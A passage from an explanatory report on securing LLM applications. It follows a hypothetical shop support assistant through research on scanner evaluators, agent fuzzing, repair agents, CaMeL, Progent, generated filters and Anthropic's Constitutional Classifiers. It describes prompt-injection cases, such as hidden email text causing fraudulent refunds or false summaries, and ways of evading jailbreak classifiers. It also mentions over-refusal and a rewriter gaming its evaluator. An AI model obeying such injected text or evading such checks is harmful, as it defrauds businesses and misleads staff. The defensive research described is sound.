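Replacing a few bad evaluators brings much of the benefit of replacing them all, at little cost. When Erez and colleagues switched to Grok 4.1 only in the few categories where it helped most, garak's accuracy rose from 72% to 81.9%. This added 15 cents to a scan that cost between $14 and $15. Further replacements brought accuracy to 88.6% for an extra $1.66. Accuracy peaked at 89.9% with 17 evaluators replaced and fell to 89.3% with all of them replaced, which added $5.25. The researchers measured accuracy against GPT-5.2's labels.

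Clear written criteria seem to help as well. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, the evaluator that agreed best with people was a language model given written criteria and limited to yes-or-no answers. Its Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, was 0.81. OpenAI Moderation scored 0.21. When an evaluator gives scores from 1 to 5 instead, the success rate depends heavily on the cut-off. The same scores produced a rate of 4.6% when a score of 3 was enough to count as a success and 1.3% when only a 5 counted.

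A majority vote among several models is not necessarily more accurate than a single model's verdict. Erez and colleagues combined GPT-4o, Phi-4 and Grok 4.1, and the majority was right 88.1% of the time, slightly less often than Grok 4.1 alone. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found requests on which its evaluators were almost unanimous but wrong.

Judges can also show high agreement because nearly all the responses in a sample get the same verdict. *AdversaBench* (Khandelwal, 2026) had three models judge responses to 45 prompts that nearly always broke the target. Pairs of models agreed on 80% to 87% of verdicts, but their kappa scores, which correct for chance agreement, were slightly below zero. Since almost every verdict was "fail", they would have agreed about as often by chance. The study is small and has a single author, but the same arithmetic applies to any scan in which nearly all attacks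 succeed or nearly all fail.

Researchers can also restrict a test to requests that evaluators find easier to judge. *A Coin Flip for Safety* selected 41 such requests from its 100 and raised average accuracy from 57% to 70%. The restricted test doesn't cover the other 59, which may involve harms that the shop cares about.

Brokman and colleagues propose that a scanner should qualify as a test for a type of vulnerability only if its evaluator meets a minimum accuracy for that type. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that anyone who publishes success rates also report the evaluator's accuracy for each target and each attack method.

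Reading the findings is still practical for a single shop. In the example with 140 findings, the developer could read them all at a minute each and remove the 95 false alarms in a little over two hours. Finding the five misses among the other 860 responses would be harder. If she read 100 of those responses at random, she would probably see none of the five.

She can avoid much of this work when an attack leaves a trace outside the conversation, such as a wrongful refund in the payment records. A leaked address leaves no such trace, so she still needs an evaluator that reads the reply to detect it.

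## Can flaws in the code and permissions around the model be repaired automatically?

Two of the support assistant's three flaws, the unsafe staff page and the missing refund limit, are outside the model. Programmers know how to fix both, and researchers have measured how well automated tools can find and patch such flaws.

### Model output in sensitive operations

Some operations are dangerous if an outsider controls what goes into them, such as querying a database, passing a command to the operating system's shell, displaying a web page or, in an agent, calling a tool that pays money or sends mail. Security researchers call such an operation a sink, and they call the point where outside text enters the program a source. The program has a flaw if text can get from a source to a sink without an adequate check. In the shop, a customer's email is the source, the model turns it into a summary,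 and the staff page is the sink.

Agents are hard to analyze with established methods for tracing data from source to sink. The model chooses which tool to call while the program is running, so the code often contains no direct link between the user's message and the tool. Randomly changing the input, a standard way to test programs that read files, doesn't help much either, because swapping a few characters won't turn a request for a web search into a request for a refund.

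Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Make Agent Defeat Agent*, deal with both problems by working backwards from the sinks. Their tool, AgentFuzz, works as follows:

1. It searches an agent's code for operations on a fixed list of sinks and traces back which functions lead to each one.
2. A language model reads the names of those functions and writes an ordinary request that should make the agent use them. If the name mentions a document search with a permission check, the request asks for such a search.
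3. AgentFuzz sends the request to the running agent and records which functions ran.
4. It scores each request and changes the most promising ones. If the agent chose the wrong tool, a model rewrites the request. If the right tool ran but a condition in the code blocked the way, a solver works out which text would satisfy the condition.
5. Once a request reaches the sink, AgentFuzz adds a harmless test command and checks whether the command gets there too.

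The score in step four is F = 0.5S + 0.5D − P. S is a rating from 0 to 10 of how closely the functions that ran match the target in meaning. D is 1/x, where x is the remaining distance in the code between the request and the sink. P is a penalty that grows each time AgentFuzz picks the same request, so that the search doesn't get stuck. When the researchers removed S, the tool found 27 flaws instead of 34.

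AgentFuzz examined 828 calls to sensitive operations in 20 popular open-source agents, and those 34 flaws came from 14 of them. The researchers confirmed all 34 by hand. LLMSmith, an earlier tool that analyses only the code, found 10 of the same flaws and raised 332 false alarms. AgentFuzz avoids most false alarms because it reports a flaw only after a test command has reached a sensitive operation.

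AgentFuzz misses some flaws. Liu and colleagues report a recall of 97%, but they measured it against a list that came almost entirely from the tool's own findings. They also checked 83 of the calls that AgentFuzz had cleared and found one real flaw, in which the agent stored hostile text and ran it only after a second message. If the same rate holds for the other cleared calls, the tool missed about ten flaws and its recall is closer to 78%, although this estimate is uncertain because it rests on a single case.

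Other researchers have extended the approach to flaws that arise only when an agent uses several tools in a row (*ChainFuzzer*, 2026) and to requests that make an agent exhaust its computing resources (*Autonomy Comes with Costs*). The second paper reports 36 flaws in 16 of 20 agents.

Some agents in the AgentFuzz study relied on the model for protection. Microsoft's TaskWeaver, for instance, prompted the model to reject risky requests. To exploit 14 of the 34 flaws, Liu and colleagues had to get past the model's instructions or refusals, and simple prompt injections were enough.

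### How well repair agents do

Finding a flaw this way gives a developer an input that triggers it, which a repair agent also needs. A repair agent is a program in which a language model reads and edits a code base and may run tests. In *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities*, Ma, Rong and colleagues (2026) tested whether such agents can fix flaws that involve a model.

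Ma and colleagues started with 2,888 published vulnerabilities in 230 open-source AI components. Five researchers reviewed the records by hand and kept 116 that belonged to LLM software. In 41 of these, the attack works only if a language model does something, such as write a query or choose a tool. They call these LLM-in-the-loop vulnerabilities, and just over half are rated critical. The other 75 can be exploited without a model. One example is a web interface that lets outsiders write files anywhere.

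The table sorts the 41 vulnerabilities by what the software does with the model's output. The last column shows how many were repaired by the most successful combination, an agent called OpenHands running on GPT-5.2-Codex.

| What happens to the model's output | Vulnerabilities | Repaired by the best combination |
|---|---|---|
| The program runs it as code or as a formula | 20 | 15 |
| The program sends it to a database as a query | 7 | 2 |
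| It selects a tool or supplies the tool's inputs | 7 | 2 |
| The program displays it as part of a page | 4 | 1 |
| Other code parses it and acts on the result | 3 | 2 |
| All | 41 | 22 |

The researchers tested five repair agents with four models each, 20 combinations in all. Each agent received a description of the vulnerability but no hint of the solution. A patch counted as a success only if the program still built, no attack test did harm and every test of normal behaviour passed. The attack tests included the published exploit and variants that use the same weakness in other ways, because a patch might block only the example the agent knows about.

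On average, the combinations repaired 25.8% of the 41 LLM-in-the-loop vulnerabilities and 36.6% of the other 75, but results varied widely. OpenHands with GPT-4o, a model from 2024, repaired only 3 of the 41. The best combination repaired the two groups at nearly the same rate, 54% and 56% respectively.

It is unclear how much of the average gap comes from the involvement of a model. The odds of a successful repair were 0.58 times as high for LLM-in-the-loop vulnerabilities as for the others (95% confidence interval 0.35 to 0.96). Adjusting for other factors one at a time, such as programming language or severity, barely changed this ratio, but adjusting for all of them together raised it to 0.78. Ma and colleagues give no interval for that figure, so the remaining gap could be due to chance. If the difference is real, one plausible reason is that the correct patches are longer. Developers'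 fixes changed a median of 43 lines for LLM-in-the-loop vulnerabilities and 14 for the rest.

On average, the agents did best when other code parsed the model's output, but that category contains only three vulnerabilities. Among the larger categories, they did best when the program ran generated code. Ma and colleagues suspect this is because the dangerous operation is usually a single, easily recognised function. Displayed output was the hardest category, with 15 of the 20 combinations repairing none of its vulnerabilities, but it contains only four. The researchers attribute the difficulty to having to block hostile formatting while keeping the legitimate kind. The shop's staff page avoids this difficulty because it only has to show plain text, so its developer can encode everything.

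### Typical wrong patches

Of the failed attempts that produced a patch, 72.3% met only one of the two requirements. Most of these patches left part of the attack working, and the rest stopped the attack but broke something users need.

Ma and colleagues describe an example of each. In LlamaIndex, a toolkit for connecting models to data, a model writes database queries and the program runs them. An attacker could get the model to write a query that creates files on the server. The repair agent added a filter that rejects queries containing certain dangerous words, but it also blocked harmless queries in which one of those words, "attach", was part of a name. The developers' fix used a database feature that blocks the dangerous action however the query is worded and still lets the program read data.

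The second case resembles the shop's staff page. ChuanhuChatGPT, a chat interface, displayed the model's output without cleaning it, so hostile code could run in the user's browser. The repair agent encoded the output where the program normally processes messages. Messages that already had a certain wrapper skipped that step, and one attack variant still worked. The developers instead put the check at the last step before display, which every message has to pass.

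In both cases the agent filtered the text, while the developers put the restriction at the sink. A text filter has to cover every way of writing an attack and every route to the sink.

### Why the tests replay the same attacks

In all of these tests, Ma and colleagues recorded examples of hostile model output and fed the same text to the program before and after each patch, rather than using a live model. A live model's output varies from run to run, so they could not have told whether a patch had worked or the model had behaved differently.

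The method tests whether the surrounding code stays safe once the model has produced hostile output. It doesn't test how easily an attacker can cause that output, which the researchers treat as a separate problem. A patch that only told the model to be more careful would therefore fail the test, even if it made attacks rarer. This standard is reasonable because the code should stay safe whatever the model writes.

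However, a fixed set of attacks can't cover everything a model might write. The researchers also kept only the attack variants that the developers' official fix blocked. This ensured that each variant tested the right flaw, but it means the tests can't reveal a weakness in the official fix or in a patch that copies it.

### Automatic repair of ordinary software

The largest test of automatic repair so far was the AI Cyber Challenge, which DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, ran from 2023 to 2025. It did not involve LLM applications. In the final, seven teams entered systems that had to find and patch vulnerabilities in real open-source programs, into which the organisers had inserted known flaws. The systems ran for about 143 hours without human help, and each team had $85,000 for computing and $50,000 for language models.

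According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the teams together found 54 of the 63 inserted flaws and patched 43, which is 68% of the total and 80% of those found. DARPA first gave the total as 70 and later corrected it. The systems took 45 minutes on average to submit a patch, and completed tasks cost about $152 each. The systems also found 18 real vulnerabilities beyond the inserted ones and submitted patches for 11. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* shows that all 11 patches were for Java programs and none were for C. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the finalists found 83 more vulnerabilities in widely used software during a follow-up programme that ended in March 2026.

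The contest could score repairs automatically because most flaws had a clear symptom. A team proved it had found a flaw by submitting an input that crashed the program or set off an alarm in a monitoring tool. The organisers could then run that input, and other teams' inputs for the same flaw, on the patched program.

These checks still let many bad patches through. For *SoK*, their analysis of the contest, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) gave two simpler repair agents the crashing inputs for the same 63 flaws. One was Claude Code, a general programming assistant, running on an early 2025 model. It wrote patches for 53 flaws that passed every automatic check: the program built, the crash was gone and the program's own tests passed. Two reviewers then read the patches and rejected those for 20 of the 53 flaws (37.7%). The rejection rate for the other agent, which specialises in security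 patches, was 45.6%.

Many of the rejected patches stopped the crash but left its cause in place. When a program was caught in an endless loop, the agents tended to limit the number of iterations without fixing the mistake that kept it looping. Other patches changed what the program does. One stopped an image library from crashing but made it produce the wrong colours at the edges of pictures, an error that none of the library's tests covered.

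The contestants' own patches varied widely in quality. Team Atlanta, which won, scored 83.8% for accuracy, while the fourth-placed team scored 23.3%, mostly because of a burst of bad submissions on one or two challenges. Zhang and colleagues found that the more accurate systems tested a patch against several crashing inputs, searched for new crashing inputs after patching, or had a model criticise the patch before submission.

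A 2026 study by the password manager company 1Password gives a less favourable picture. For 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026), the researchers had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 patch six newly published flaws. They analysed 6,080 patches:

| Result | Share of patches |
|---|---|
| Fixed the flaw and changed nothing else | 26.0% |
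| Fixed the flaw but wrongly changed the program's behaviour | 20.1% |
| Left the flaw, added a new one, or both | 53.9% |

Some of the prompts deliberately contained wrong information about the cause or the fix. With only correct information, the share of clean fixes rose to 31%, and with wrong information it fell to 15%. A developer who gives a repair agent a mistaken diagnosis may get a worse patch.

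The six flaws were unusually hard, since the researchers chose ones whose fixes involve several files, functions or paths through the code. Rates also varied widely between flaws, so 26% is a poor guide to the rate for an average bug. 1Password adds that critics thought its cost limits and default settings had limited the tools' performance. But the patches also had a familiar weakness. In Spring AI, a toolkit for building LLM applications, user input reached a component that evaluates expressions. Both models often altered selected characters in the input instead of replacing the component with a restricted version, which was the proper fix.

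These percentages do not show that flaws involving a model are much harder to repair than ordinary ones. The 43 flaws patched in DARPA's contest are the combined result of seven expensive systems. Claude Code alone produced acceptable patches for 33 of the 63 flaws over three runs, or 52%, close to the 54% that the best combination achieved in Ma and colleagues' test. That 54% might shrink if somebody reviewed the patches, since those researchers counted every patch that passed their tests as correct. But their tests were more varied than the contest's basic checks and probably caught some patches that a reviewer would have rejected.

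### Tests for the shop's code

The shop's developer could give both of her code flaws to a repair agent if she first writes automated tests. For the staff page, one set of tests would enter the hostile snippet and half a dozen variants, and check in a browser that none of them runs. A second set would enter harmless summaries that a crude filter might damage, such as "customer says the kettle holds <1.5 litres", and check that each appears in full. The second set would catch a patch that stops the attacks by deleting everything after an opening angle bracket.

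Tests for the refund tool are just as easy to run, but somebody has to decide what they should check. A refund of £99 should go through and one of £101 should wait for approval. If the managers meant the limit to apply to each order, the second of two £60 refunds on the same order should be blocked, but an agent given only a test for single refunds will probably write a patch that lets it through.

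### Keeping instructions away from data

A refund limit does nothing about an email that makes the assistant refund the wrong person's order. For that, the software has to control what the assistant may do on the strength of text from a stranger. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, does this by giving the work to two models. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a later extension of the system, describes how the parts fit together. In the shop, they would work like this:

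1. The privileged model receives the employee's request to work through the inbox but never sees an email. It writes a plan in a restricted form of the programming language Python: for each email, find the order number and the problem, look up the order, issue a refund if one is due and reply to the sender.
2. The quarantined model reads the emails and fills in the blanks, such as the order number. It has no access to tools.
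3. An interpreter, the program that carries out the plan, stores each of these values with labels that record where it came from and who may read it.
4. Before every tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against the shop's rules.

A hidden instruction can still change the quarantined model's output, for instance by making it report a stranger's order number. But that model can't add a step to the plan, so the attacker can only change values. Step four therefore needs a rule that accepts an order number from an email only if the order belongs to the sender. This rule blocks the refund, as long as the shop can verify who sent the email. The labels also protect data. If a customer's address is labeled as readable only by her and the staff, the interpreter won't put it in a reply to anyone else.

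Restricting which services an agent can reach gives weaker protection than CaMeL when used alone. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that an agent with permission to send mail can leak confidential data in a plausible message. CaMeL can let the agent send mail while preventing it from including that data.

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, while the agent's performance on its normal tasks remained comparable. Performance might drop more at the shop, because the privileged model writes the plan before anyone has read the emails and can't provide for every request. If a customer wanted both a refund for the postage and a change of address, her request might fall outside the plan, and an employee would have to deal with her email.

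### Permission rules that a model writes

CaMeL's checks are only as good as their rules, and writing rules for every task by hand would take a lot of work. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) has a language model write them. A rule allows or forbids calls to a particular tool and can restrict the inputs, for example by permitting messages to only one recipient. Progent checks every tool call against the rules and blocks any call that no rule allows. No language model takes part in this check, so instructions in an email cannot override it.

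The rules have to change as the agent learns more. In Shi and colleagues' example, a user asks an agent to do the weekly tasks in Alice's email. At first, the rules only allow the agent to find that email. In it, Alice asks for a summary of the user's recent emails, posted to the user's account on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent now needs permission to read those emails and post to Slack. One of the recent emails contains a hidden instruction to forward the whole inbox to an outsider, which would require another permission.

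A model proposes each change to the rules, and it may have read the hostile email too. Progent therefore passes every proposal to a solver, a program that can prove statements about logical formulas. If A(P) is the set of tool calls that the current rules P allow, and P′ is the proposed new version, the solver checks whether

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

If the new rules allow nothing that the old ones did not, the change takes effect automatically. Otherwise it needs approval, either from a person or from a setting that the user has chosen in advance. In tests on AgentDojo, 6% of the changes needed approval.

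The researchers ran most of their tests with an agent based on GPT-4o. Without protection, attacks on AgentDojo succeeded 39.9% of the time. An initial set of rules, written from the user's request alone, reduced this to 2.5%. When the model could also update the rules and Progent approved every proposal automatically, the rate was 1.0%. When a person reviewed the rules and every extension, it was 0%. Shi and colleagues report that the agent completed about as many normal tasks as it did without protection, though it completed fewer when the rules were fixed at the start than when the model could extend them.

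On another benchmark, ASB, the attack success rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the remaining attacks used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of tools the task needed. Shi and colleagues think even a person would struggle to tell them apart without knowing which tools to trust. When people wrote the rules, the rate fell to zero.

These are the developers' own results, and *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) raises several objections to Progent. Its guarantee depends on correct and complete rules, and writing them by hand is prone to error. It checks only tool calls, so it does nothing about attacks on the text that the agent writes. Hostile text in a tool's result may also lead the model to relax the rules during an update. This matters most when approval is automatic, because the solver can detect that a proposed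 update adds a permission but cannot judge whether the task needs it.

The shop's request is also harder to write rules for than many of those in AgentDojo, which often make the user's goal clear. "Work through the inbox" could justify almost any refund. If the model limited the rules to one customer's orders while the assistant handled her email, the next customer's email would require an extension, and an employee might have to approve dozens of extensions each morning. People who approve that many similar requests tend to stop reading them. It would be simpler to start a new session for each email, with access only to that customer's orders. This follows David C's rule about dropping privileges, and the shop could enforce it in ordinary code.

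### What remains after both repairs

Suppose the shop makes all these changes. The page encodes its summaries, and the payment software holds back anything over £100. The software refunds only orders that the email's sender placed, and sends the money only to the original payer. If the email with the hidden instruction arrives again, the model may still obey it, but the payment software will block a refund on an order the sender didn't place.

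The next attacker buys a toaster for £60 and emails to ask when it will arrive. Hidden text in the email makes the model record that the toaster came broken and that she is due a full refund. Every check passes because the order is hers, the amount is under the limit and the money goes back to her own card. The shop could require a photograph or wait for the return, but then the assistant would settle fewer cases without help, and the model could also misjudge the photograph.

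An attacker could also deceive the employee who approves refunds. If hidden text makes the model write in its summary that a manager has already agreed to a £400 refund, the page will display the sentence safely and the payment software will require approval as it should, but the employee who approves the refund will have read a false summary. A code test can confirm that the page shows the summary exactly as the model wrote it, but not that the summary is true.

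## Do automatically generated filters and prompt changes stop attacks?

The toaster email passes every check in the shop's code, but a filter might still stop it by recognising the hidden text before the model reads it. Tools can produce such defences automatically by turning a scanner's finding into a filter rule, a training example for a classifier, or a new line in the system prompt.

### From a finding to a filter rule

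A filter rule describes a kind of text and what to do with it. If a scan shows that the assistant follows instructions hidden from human readers, the rule might reject any email that contains invisible text.

Fujitsu's product, which is meant to write such rules automatically, divides the work among three AI agents. According to Fujitsu's *Next-generation security through AI agent collaboration* (2025), an attack agent and a test agent make up the scanner, and a defence agent forms the guardrail. Neither that document nor Fujitsu's *Automating Security Operations with AI* explains how the system writes a rule or reports what share of attacks the rules stop. In one of Fujitsu's examples, the guardrail blocks a question about the main components of TNT. Some people would call this an over-refusal, since the answer is in any encyclopedia.

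Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, describe a method for writing rules in more detail:

1. A language model reads one successful attack, summarises its strategy and writes similar attacks with other harmful goals. The researchers call this proliferation and make 1,000 attempts for each kind of attack.
2. A model writes a regular expression, a search pattern that can match many variations of a text.
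3. A program tries the pattern on the attacks and on a fixed set of harmless messages.
4. The model revises the pattern to catch more of the attacks and fewer of the harmless messages.

### From a finding to a better classifier

The generated attacks can also train a classifier that screens inputs. Peng and colleagues compared this kind of classifier with the regular expressions and three other methods, using six kinds of jailbreak against three models, including GPT-4o. They tested each method on new attacks of the same kinds and on variants, such as a request in a different code.

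Retrained on one example of each kind of attack, the classifier cut the attack success rate by 99.6% on attacks of the same kinds and by 93.6% on the variants. The regular expressions cut the rate more than 15-fold on the same kinds, but lost much more of their effect on the variants than the classifier did, as expected, since they depend on the form of the text.

Much of the classifier's success came from training on the generated attacks. Without them, the average attack success rate across both sets was 12%, and with 1,000 generated attacks of each kind it fell to about 1.3%. The shop could therefore train a better filter from a single poisoned email by first having a model write hundreds of similar ones.

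Retraining barely increased the number of harmless messages the classifier blocked. But the harmless messages used for training and testing came from the same collection of ChatGPT conversations, which Peng and colleagues acknowledge probably helped. The classifier might block more harmless messages of other kinds, such as customer complaints. The researchers also chose the attack variants in advance, so nobody adjusted an attack after seeing the new classifier. They warn that attackers who know about the method may find ways to exploit it.

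### From a finding to a new system prompt

SPLX's tool rewrites a system prompt after a scan but leaves the developer to check whether the new version works. BSides Las Vegas' *Prompt Hardener* (2025), an entry in a security conference's programme, describes an open-source toolkit that includes such a check:

1. A language model evaluates the existing system prompt.
2. The toolkit rewrites the prompt using known techniques. One is spotlighting, which marks outside text so that the model can tell it apart from instructions. Another encloses part of the prompt in random characters, which makes the boundary hard for an attacker to imitate.
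3. The toolkit tests the result with several categories of injection.

A tool that rewrites prompts needs details of how the attacks worked. Enkrypt AI's *harden_system_prompt* takes the current prompt and a summary of up to 20 categories in which attacks succeeded most often. A sample entry in its documentation gives the number of tests in a category and the percentage that succeeded. Figures like these could show that the shop's assistant often leaks data, but not which kind of email causes the leak. With only that information, a model could do little more than add a general warning to the prompt.

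A longer system prompt also takes more computing, because the model has to process it with every message. Caching reduces this work by letting the provider reuse earlier processing of the part of the input that stays the same. SplxAI's *System Prompt Hardening* argues that caching has weakened the case for relying on guardrails alone.

Adding text to a prompt can also make it less effective. *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested two short safety prompts with and without three example exchanges, which are commonly used to show a model what kind of answer to give. The role prompt described the model as a safe and harmless assistant, and the task prompt told it that its task was to give safe answers and refuse harmful requests. In the results below, the examples were ordinary questions with ordinary answers.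 The figures are the percentages of responses that a judge model rated safe when the researchers applied six kinds of jailbreak to 520 harmful requests.

| Model | No defence | Role prompt | Role prompt and examples | Task prompt | Task prompt and examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangu-Embedded-7B | 84.3 | 94.9 | 99.2 | 96.0 | 94.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.6 | 98.8 | 99.8 | 93.1 | 97.8 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 86.5 | 95.5 | 95.1 | 92.7 | 83.0 |
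| Qwen-7B-Chat | 79.0 | 94.6 | 95.2 | 96.5 | 75.3 |
| Qwen3-8B-Think | 52.0 | 90.8 | 85.8 | 77.4 | 72.5 |

Both prompts made every model safer. But with three harmless questions added to the task prompt, Llama-2 and Qwen-7B gave fewer safe responses than they had with no defence.

Wang and colleagues conclude that adding examples strengthens role prompts and weakens task prompts. Their evidence that examples strengthen role prompts is weak. The average gain they report excludes Qwen3-8B-Think, which reasons before it answers and did worse with examples. On average across all four of their datasets, adding examples reduced safety by 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points for role prompts and 3.0 to 4.0 for task prompts.

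They explain the damage to task prompts by the way models distribute attention over their input. If the instruction has length L₀ and the examples have length L_F, they estimate that the instruction's share of attention shrinks roughly in proportion to

L₀ ÷ (L₀ + L_F)

Examples would dilute a role prompt in the same way, but the researchers argue that they also reinforce the role. The theory doesn't explain why Qwen3-8B's task prompt worked better with ordinary examples.

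All the models in the table are small and the attacks were a fixed set, so we can't infer much from the percentages about a current frontier model or a persistent attacker. They do show that a developer can't judge a new line in a prompt by itself. If a tool adds a warning about refunds to the shop's prompt, the developer has to retest the prompt against the older attacks too.

### When the attacker can respond

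Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RvB*, built a closed loop in which an attacking agent and a defending agent take turns. In one experiment, the defender wrote rules for NeMo Guardrails:

1. The attacker takes harmful requests from HarmBench, a public test set, and makes up to 30 attempts to get each one past the guardrail.
2. The defender reads the successful attacks, looks for patterns and adds general rules against them.
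3. The system tries the new rules on harmless requests, three for every harmful one.
4. The attacker starts again against the updated guardrail.

At first the guardrail stopped none of the harmful requests. By the fourth round it stopped 45%, and the attacks that succeeded took 11.09 attempts on average, up from 1.50. The new rules also worked better against attacks from earlier rounds, so the defender wasn't just replacing old protections with new ones. False alarms stayed rare, but a language model wrote the harmless requests, and real customers may phrase theirs less predictably.

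The guardrail looked much stronger on fixed tests. Its final version stopped 99% of a sample from JailbreakBench and 100% of a sample from AdvBench, two public collections. In the last round of the experiment, the attacker still broke through on 55% of requests because it could keep revising its attempts. If the shop's developer tested a new filter only on a public list, she could easily overestimate how well it stops attacks.

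Huang and colleagues protected a weak model, Qwen2-7B-Instruct, so that the results would depend on the guardrail. A stronger model would refuse some requests that the filter missed. They estimate that the model calls for round four, including the attacker's, would cost $4.31 at commercial prices. A small company could afford such a loop, but so could an attacker, who could easily make eleven attempts with a script.

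The same approach did better on ordinary code. In a pharmacy management program with ten chosen flaws, the agents fixed 90% of them without breaking the service. In up to 60% of test cases, the patch from a comparison system without an attacking agent stopped the attack only by disrupting the service. The results for code and filters aren't directly comparable, because the ten flaws stayed the same from round to round while the jailbreaks kept changing.

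### Rewriting an answer instead of blocking it

If a guardrail blocks the assistant's reply, a customer with a real complaint may get no answer. In *RAIL Guard*, Verma, Prasun and Kumar (2026) tested whether a system could repair bad replies instead of blocking them. Four models answered prompts on subjects such as healthcare, law and programming. An evaluator scored the answers from 0 to 10 on eight qualities, including safety, privacy and transparency. Of 4,276 answers, 426 had an overall score below 7, and the researchers tried to repair these in three ways, with up to three attempts each.

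| Method | Answers repaired | Usefulness afterwards, from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Discard the answer and ask again without feedback | 49.1% | 4.74 |
| Give the evaluator's feedback to the original model | 60.3% | 4.78 |
| Have a separate, safety-tuned model rewrite the answer | 96.9% | 3.65 |

The most successful repair method lowered the answers' usefulness score by 22.3% from the original 4.70. The method that gave feedback to the original model preserved usefulness, but 21 of the 169 answers it failed to repair ended up with lower quality than before.

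The 96.9% does not measure the share of attacks that the system stopped, because only 15% of the prompts were adversarial and an answer counted as repaired when the evaluator that had supplied the feedback scored it highly enough. A rewriting model can learn to get higher scores from an evaluator without making the answer safer in a way that people would recognise. Verma and colleagues, who developed the system, say that future work should compare the system's scores with human judgements.

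Rewriting a reply also can't undo a refund that an agent has already paid, so in a second experiment the evaluator checked tool calls before the agent carried them out. Each version of the system was run 1,600 times. Without a guardrail, 10.6% of runs led to an unsafe tool call. Checking each call first reduced this to 7.7%, and also letting the agent revise its plan after a blocked call reduced it to 7.1%, though that last difference could easily be due to chance. The agents completed about as many tasks as they did without a guardrail, and the version with both checks and revision had a false-positive rate of 1.7%.

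This is a real improvement with little downside, but about two-thirds of the unsafe calls still went ahead. In the toaster email example, the evaluator would be checking a £60 refund to the right customer for an item she apparently reported broken. It would probably allow the refund unless it also checked the email and detected the hidden text.

### What a well-funded filter can do

Companies that build models can put far more work into a filter than a shop can. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are designed to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe how the company makes them:

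1. Researchers write a constitution, a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content in ordinary language. For instance, it permits explanations of school chemistry and forbids advice on purifying restricted chemicals.
2. A language model writes requests and answers for the categories on the list.
3. Models translate and paraphrase these examples, combine them with known jailbreaks and generate new attacks.
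4. The researchers train one classifier to screen inputs and another to screen outputs. The output classifier scores the answer while the model is still writing it and can cut it off partway.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack an early version and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, one that works on most questions in a subject. In an estimated 3,000 or more hours of attempts, nobody got answers to all ten test questions with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. One reported jailbreak appeared to succeed because an error in the surrounding software let through up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had raised an alarm.

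That version refused too many harmless requests for everyday use, so the researchers trained another. In automated tests, a model with the new classifiers refused over 95% of jailbreaks, compared with 14% without them. The classifiers increased refusals of real users' messages by 0.38 percentage points and required 23.7% more computation. The 3,000 hours of human attacks are only indirect evidence for this second version, because the participants had attacked the first.

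Anthropic's later tests showed that attackers could evade the classifiers by scattering a forbidden request through harmless text, or by having the model disguise its answer so that the output classifier couldn't recognize it as harmful without the question. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) introduced an exchange classifier, which evaluates the question and answer together. It was more robust but needed 50% more compute than the older design, so the researchers looked for ways to avoid running it on every message.

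Their final system first uses a linear probe, a very small classifier that reads the numbers the protected model has already computed while writing its answer. In its simplest form, it calculates

p(harmful) = σ(w · a + b)

where a is a list of the model's internal values, w and b are weights set in training, and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. The probe costs almost nothing because the model has already done most of the work. When its score is high, which happened for about 5.5% of traffic, a larger classifier reads the exchange too. The system then combines the two raw scores, before conversion by σ, with weights of 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the classifier.

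The table compares the successive designs. A high-risk finding is an attack that got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions.

| Design | Computing cost, older design = 100 | High-risk findings per 1,000 attempts | Real messages refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
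| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a larger classifier | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The new design uses much less computing than the older one. If the older design added about 24% to the computing needed to run the model, as in 2025, the new one would add less than 1%. The evidence that the new design is more robust is weaker. Testers found one high-risk attack on the final system in about 198,000 attempts and 1,736 hours. At the older design's rate, that many attempts would be expected to produce 3.7 such attacks, but would still produce one or none about 12% of the time by chance.

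No tester found a universal jailbreak for the final system. The paid testing programme didn't find one for the third design in the table either, but Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote that outside experts later broke that design with substantial effort and automated tools. People with more skill or time than the testers may also be able to break the final system.

These filters do well partly because Anthropic chose a narrow subject with fairly clear limits. Few customers need to know how to purify a restricted chemical, so a filter can block the whole subject. The shop can't block all talk of refunds, because its assistant has to discuss them, and whether a refund is legitimate depends on who is asking and what happened to the toaster. The shop also can't build the low-compute probe, because a company that rents a model usually has no access to its internal values.

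### Raising the cost and buying time

*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) found that adaptive attacks defeated most of the published defences tested, including some with previously reported attack success rates near zero.

Defenders reply that even a breakable filter can be useful, because it can make attacks take more time and effort and give the defender time to notice a new one and respond. Peng and colleagues proposed their method for this reason, after attackers had publicly broken other defences within hours of release. The experiments above support the claim that attacks take more effort, though the amount varies widely. The attacker in RvB needed about eleven attempts per success, while Anthropic's testers took 30 hours to find their one high-risk attack.

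Whether extra time helps depends on what the attacker can do before the defender responds. Peng and colleagues say their approach suits cases where each failure does little harm, or where an attacker needs many exchanges to do serious damage. Somebody also has to notice the attack. The shop could use this approach for false claims about broken toasters, because each one costs at most £100 and an employee can compare refunds with returned goods at the end of the week. It would be a poor main defence against leaks of customers' addresses, because the shop can't undo a leak and may never learn of it.

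### One attack in 10,000 messages

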